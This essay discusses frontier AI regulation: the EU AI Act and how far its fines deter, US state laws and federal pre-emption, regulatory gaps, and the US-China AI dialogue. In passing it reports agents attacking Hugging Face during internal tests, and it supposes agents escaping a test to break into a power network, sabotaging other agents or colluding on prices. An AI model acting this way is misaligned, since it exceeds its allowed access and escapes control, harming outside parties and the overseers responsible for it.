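Many people think that slowing down would be a mistake, including some who take the risks seriously. A common charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. White House adviser David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November proposals, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Those proposals include mandatory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Investors had made the same complaint about earlier calls for a slowdown, according to a Platformer column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

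The charge has some merit. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion a year and 10% from one that earns $100 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to developers at or near the frontier, which exempts most small companies but not a newcomer about to catch up. A waiting period affects the leaders more directly because they have new models to hold back.

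Investors also fear that a slowdown would threaten open-source development, in which companies publish their AI models for others to use. In Gan's model, however, if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of a common rule without needing one. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. The result is therefore more a reason to be careful about restricting openness than a plan for slowing the race.

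Amodei opposes a complete halt. He considers it infeasible and wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make AI safe and that its benefits, for instance in medicine, are too large to give up. A slowdown that delays a useful treatment also harms people, although nobody can identify them in advance.

The objection about foreign rivals depends on the size of the lead. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If US developers had to wait 90 days with each generation of models and Chinese developers never waited, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year. The real loss would be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait. It would still add up with each generation, so a rule that covers only US companies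 becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts.

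## Laws that bind several developers at once

A law can bind developers who would rather not join a voluntary agreement. If it puts the same duty on every rival, a careful company no longer falls behind by complying. A legislature can therefore supply part of the missing common authority, though only over the companies, activities and territory that its law covers.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a common authority over AI developers, at least on paper. Some US states have passed narrower laws, which the federal government has tried to override. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed on any rules for developers.

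### Who must follow the EU AI Act

One part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places duties on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company counts as a provider wherever it is based, and whether it sells access to the model or lets people download it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* classifies models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Above 10²³ operations, a model that can produce language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the AI Act presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a "systemic risk". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching this second threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the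 presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

| Type of model | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documents for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if based abroad, appoint a representative in the EU |
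| General-purpose and openly released, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish the summary |
| With systemic risk, openly released or not | Do everything in the first row, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers can follow an approved code of practice to show that they meet the basic duties. A provider that uses another method has to show the European Commission that the method is adequate.

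Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. In Fama and Jensen's terms, they keep the rights to propose, approve and carry out their own projects. The Commission gains a right to monitor them and can intervene if it finds a serious problem.

### What the Commission can demand

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

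Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. Unlike the auditors under the White House accord, who work for the companies they audit, these experts work for the Commission.

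Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to meet its duties, to reduce a risk found in the evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer its own measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. The provider could not then drop the commitment by changing its own policy, which is how Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

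*Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds are breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, withholding documents or access, supplying misleading information, and failing to carry out a measure the Commission requested. The Commission must hear the provider first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

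### How much a fine deters

A provider with a turnover of €40 billion can be fined at most €1.2 billion. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, a breach costs it €120 million on average, so the fine deters only breaches that would gain it less than that.

| Chance of the maximum fine | Gains that the fine deters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | below €120 million |
| 1 in 4 | below €300 million |
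| 1 in 2 | below €600 million |
| Certain | below €1.2 billion |

The Commission can't raise the 3% cap on fines, but it can raise the chance of catching a breach by requesting documents and testing models. It knows immediately when a provider refuses to open its model to evaluators, so the threat of a fine should work well against refusals. The threat works less well against a provider that hands over misleading documents.

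The actual fine is also likely to be below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. If the provider expects to pay a third of the maximum, a one-in-ten chance of being fined deters only breaches that would gain it less than €40 million.

The fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it can lag behind a fast-growing company's size. If the provider's turnover had risen from €10 billion to €40 billion within a year, its maximum fine would still be €300 million. A start-up with billions in investment but only €50 million in turnover would face at most €15 million, and a one-in-ten chance of that fine would deter only violations that gain it less than €1.5 million.

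This arithmetic leaves out the provider's other losses. Suppose the Commission also had the model withdrawn for six months, which cost the provider €500 million in European profits, and lost trust among customers elsewhere cost it another €300 million. The total loss would be €2 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of losing that much would deter violations worth up to €200 million instead of €120 million. But providers know that the Commission may hesitate to withdraw a model that many European businesses rely on.

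None of these figures depends on how much the breach harms others. If a breach gains the provider €150 million and costs everyone else €5 billion, a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine still leaves the provider €30 million ahead on average. The charge of 10.8 in the ten-company example worked because it equalled the harm. A capped fine can't match the harm from the largest accidents, which are the ones the rules on systemic risk are meant to prevent.

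### What US states require

No federal law in the United States puts comparable duties on developers. California and New York have passed their own laws for the most advanced models, known as frontier models, but a similar bill in Utah, HB 286, failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the Utah bill.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Utah's HB 286 |
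|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Heaviest duties start at | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue of $500 million |
| Main duty | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors may use, a child protection plan |
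| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days, or less in an emergency | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Failed in 2026 |

All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish how it manages risks, and the state can then hold it to that plan. This goes further than a voluntary policy, but the developer still writes most of the plan. SB 53 requires large developers to say how they use outside assessors but does not require an independent audit, so a regulator in California depends more on the company's own account than the Commission does.

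The fines are also much smaller than in Europe. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, that maximum deters only violations that would gain it less than $100,000, a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws probably influence large developers more through publicity and employees who report problems than through fines. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation, and HB 286 would have let them sue.

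### Federal attempts to override the states

The dispute over whether the federal government should override, or pre-empt, state AI laws began before most of these laws existed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The White House then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President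 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law.

Federal pressure may still have influenced some states. Utah's bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state's Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". A state can also weaken its law to avoid a dispute that it might have won. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that the Justice Department and xAI had brought against it. According to EPIC, the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

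Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would bar states from giving developers new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the state laws above.

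The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state rules for frontier models.

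A federal law that overrides only weaker state laws sets a floor. If it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but another state could not keep a 30-day deadline. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that injured someone, would be harder to judge. It would be stricter on timing but looser on coverage, so someone, probably a court, would have to decide whether it was more protective overall.

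### Fragmentation, burden and capture

Technology companies say that separate state laws leave them with a patchwork of rules. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The whole estimate relies on the group's own assumptions.

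*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a better argument from Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. These requirements conflict, since more effort won't necessarily satisfy both. The frontier laws, by contrast, mostly differ in strictness. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, so it can follow the strictest rule everywhere.

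At the same debate, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections, and that courts can already resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, wants states to keep testing different approaches and opposes even a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

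Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, some of which may withdraw from a state. This is a fair criticism of laws that apply to every website or chatbot, but it applies much less to the frontier laws, whose strictest requirements are for companies with revenue of at least about $500 million. Most companies that adapt someone else's model are also exempt from the EU's rules for providers. They count as providers only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and even then they only have to document their own changes.

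A harder objection is that the largest companies will shape the rules in their own favor. They know the most about the technology, can afford the most lobbyists, and are often consulted by regulators. In Europe, they could try to weaken the code of practice, since following it is a standard way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission decides whether the code is adequate, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but neither can easily replace the companies' technical knowledge.

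Having several legislatures offers some protection, because a company that persuades one still has to deal with the rest. The CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in 2026, and he signed it anyway. If Congress had already overridden state laws in that area, the industry would have had to persuade only Congress. This supports a federal floor, a national minimum that states can exceed, so that a weak federal law doesn't replace stronger state laws. Companies would get less of the uniformity they asked for.

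### Developers and models outside the rules

Compute thresholds spare small companies, but they also exempt some capable models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the EU's duties for systemic risk but not to California's frontier law. One trained with 9 × 10²⁴ is subject only to the EU's basic duties, unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk. As developers learn to get more from the same computing power, a fixed threshold will exempt a growing number of capable models. The EU Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes, but this helps only if the Commission acts in time.

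Providers of openly released models still have to meet all the duties if a model poses a systemic risk. But once thousands of people have downloaded the model, a recall can stop the provider from offering more copies but does not remove the ones already in use. If somebody takes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 3 × 10²³ to weaken its safeguards, that is 1% of the original computing, far below the one-third that would make this person a provider. Other laws may punish what people do with the altered model, but only if authorities can find them.

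Agents can cause harm before a release, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. The EU counts internal use of a model as a market release if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. It is less clear how far the duties in EU law apply to a model that a company has only tested.

Some harms are not caused by any single provider. Each of the ten companies in the earlier example could run its extra agent on a model that meets every requirement, and the shared service would still slow down. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, refers to risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. But the number of agents may overload a server even if none of them can do anything unusual. The misunderstood coffee order may not involve unusual capabilities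 either, nor may the case of two shops whose pricing agents learn not to undercut each other.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess dangers that stem from a model's use, so the Commission could narrow this gap by pressing them to test how copies of the model behave in groups, as Anthropic did. Such tests might reveal a tendency to sabotage other agents or match prices. They would show less about what happens when one company's agents interact with another's, because neither provider controls both models. To fine a provider for the result of such an interaction, the Commission would also have to show that the provider broke a rule intentionally or negligently.

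Finally, every law has limited geographic reach. The EU can regulate foreign companies because they want to sell there. A developer that never enters the European market has no obligations under these rules, even if its agents can access European computers. A large market gives a regulator influence abroad, but less over a developer that can earn enough at home.

### What the United States and China have agreed

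No court or regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so any common rule would need the consent of both governments. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round in November. The two sides use different terms for its subject. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026),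 but Xinhua's announcement uses "artificial intelligence".

In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expects the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The incident channel would let either side warn the other promptly. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

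Even a simple warning could be valuable. Suppose agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese power company's network. Without a warning, Chinese officials may mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The three coding agents with incompatible orders made the same kind of mistake. But a warning helps only if the other side believes it, and a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

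UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of US-China AI talks would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen eight days earlier, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control, a much broader aim that is harder to check.

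None of this limits how fast developers may work, and the US and China are still competing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed. Trump also rejects what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, so a joint regulator is very unlikely for now.

Gilad Abiri suggests a more modest next step in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which is to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. China and the United States could each write the same tests into law and enforce them against their own companies. Neither would have to take orders from the other, but each would need a way to confirm that the other was running the tests.
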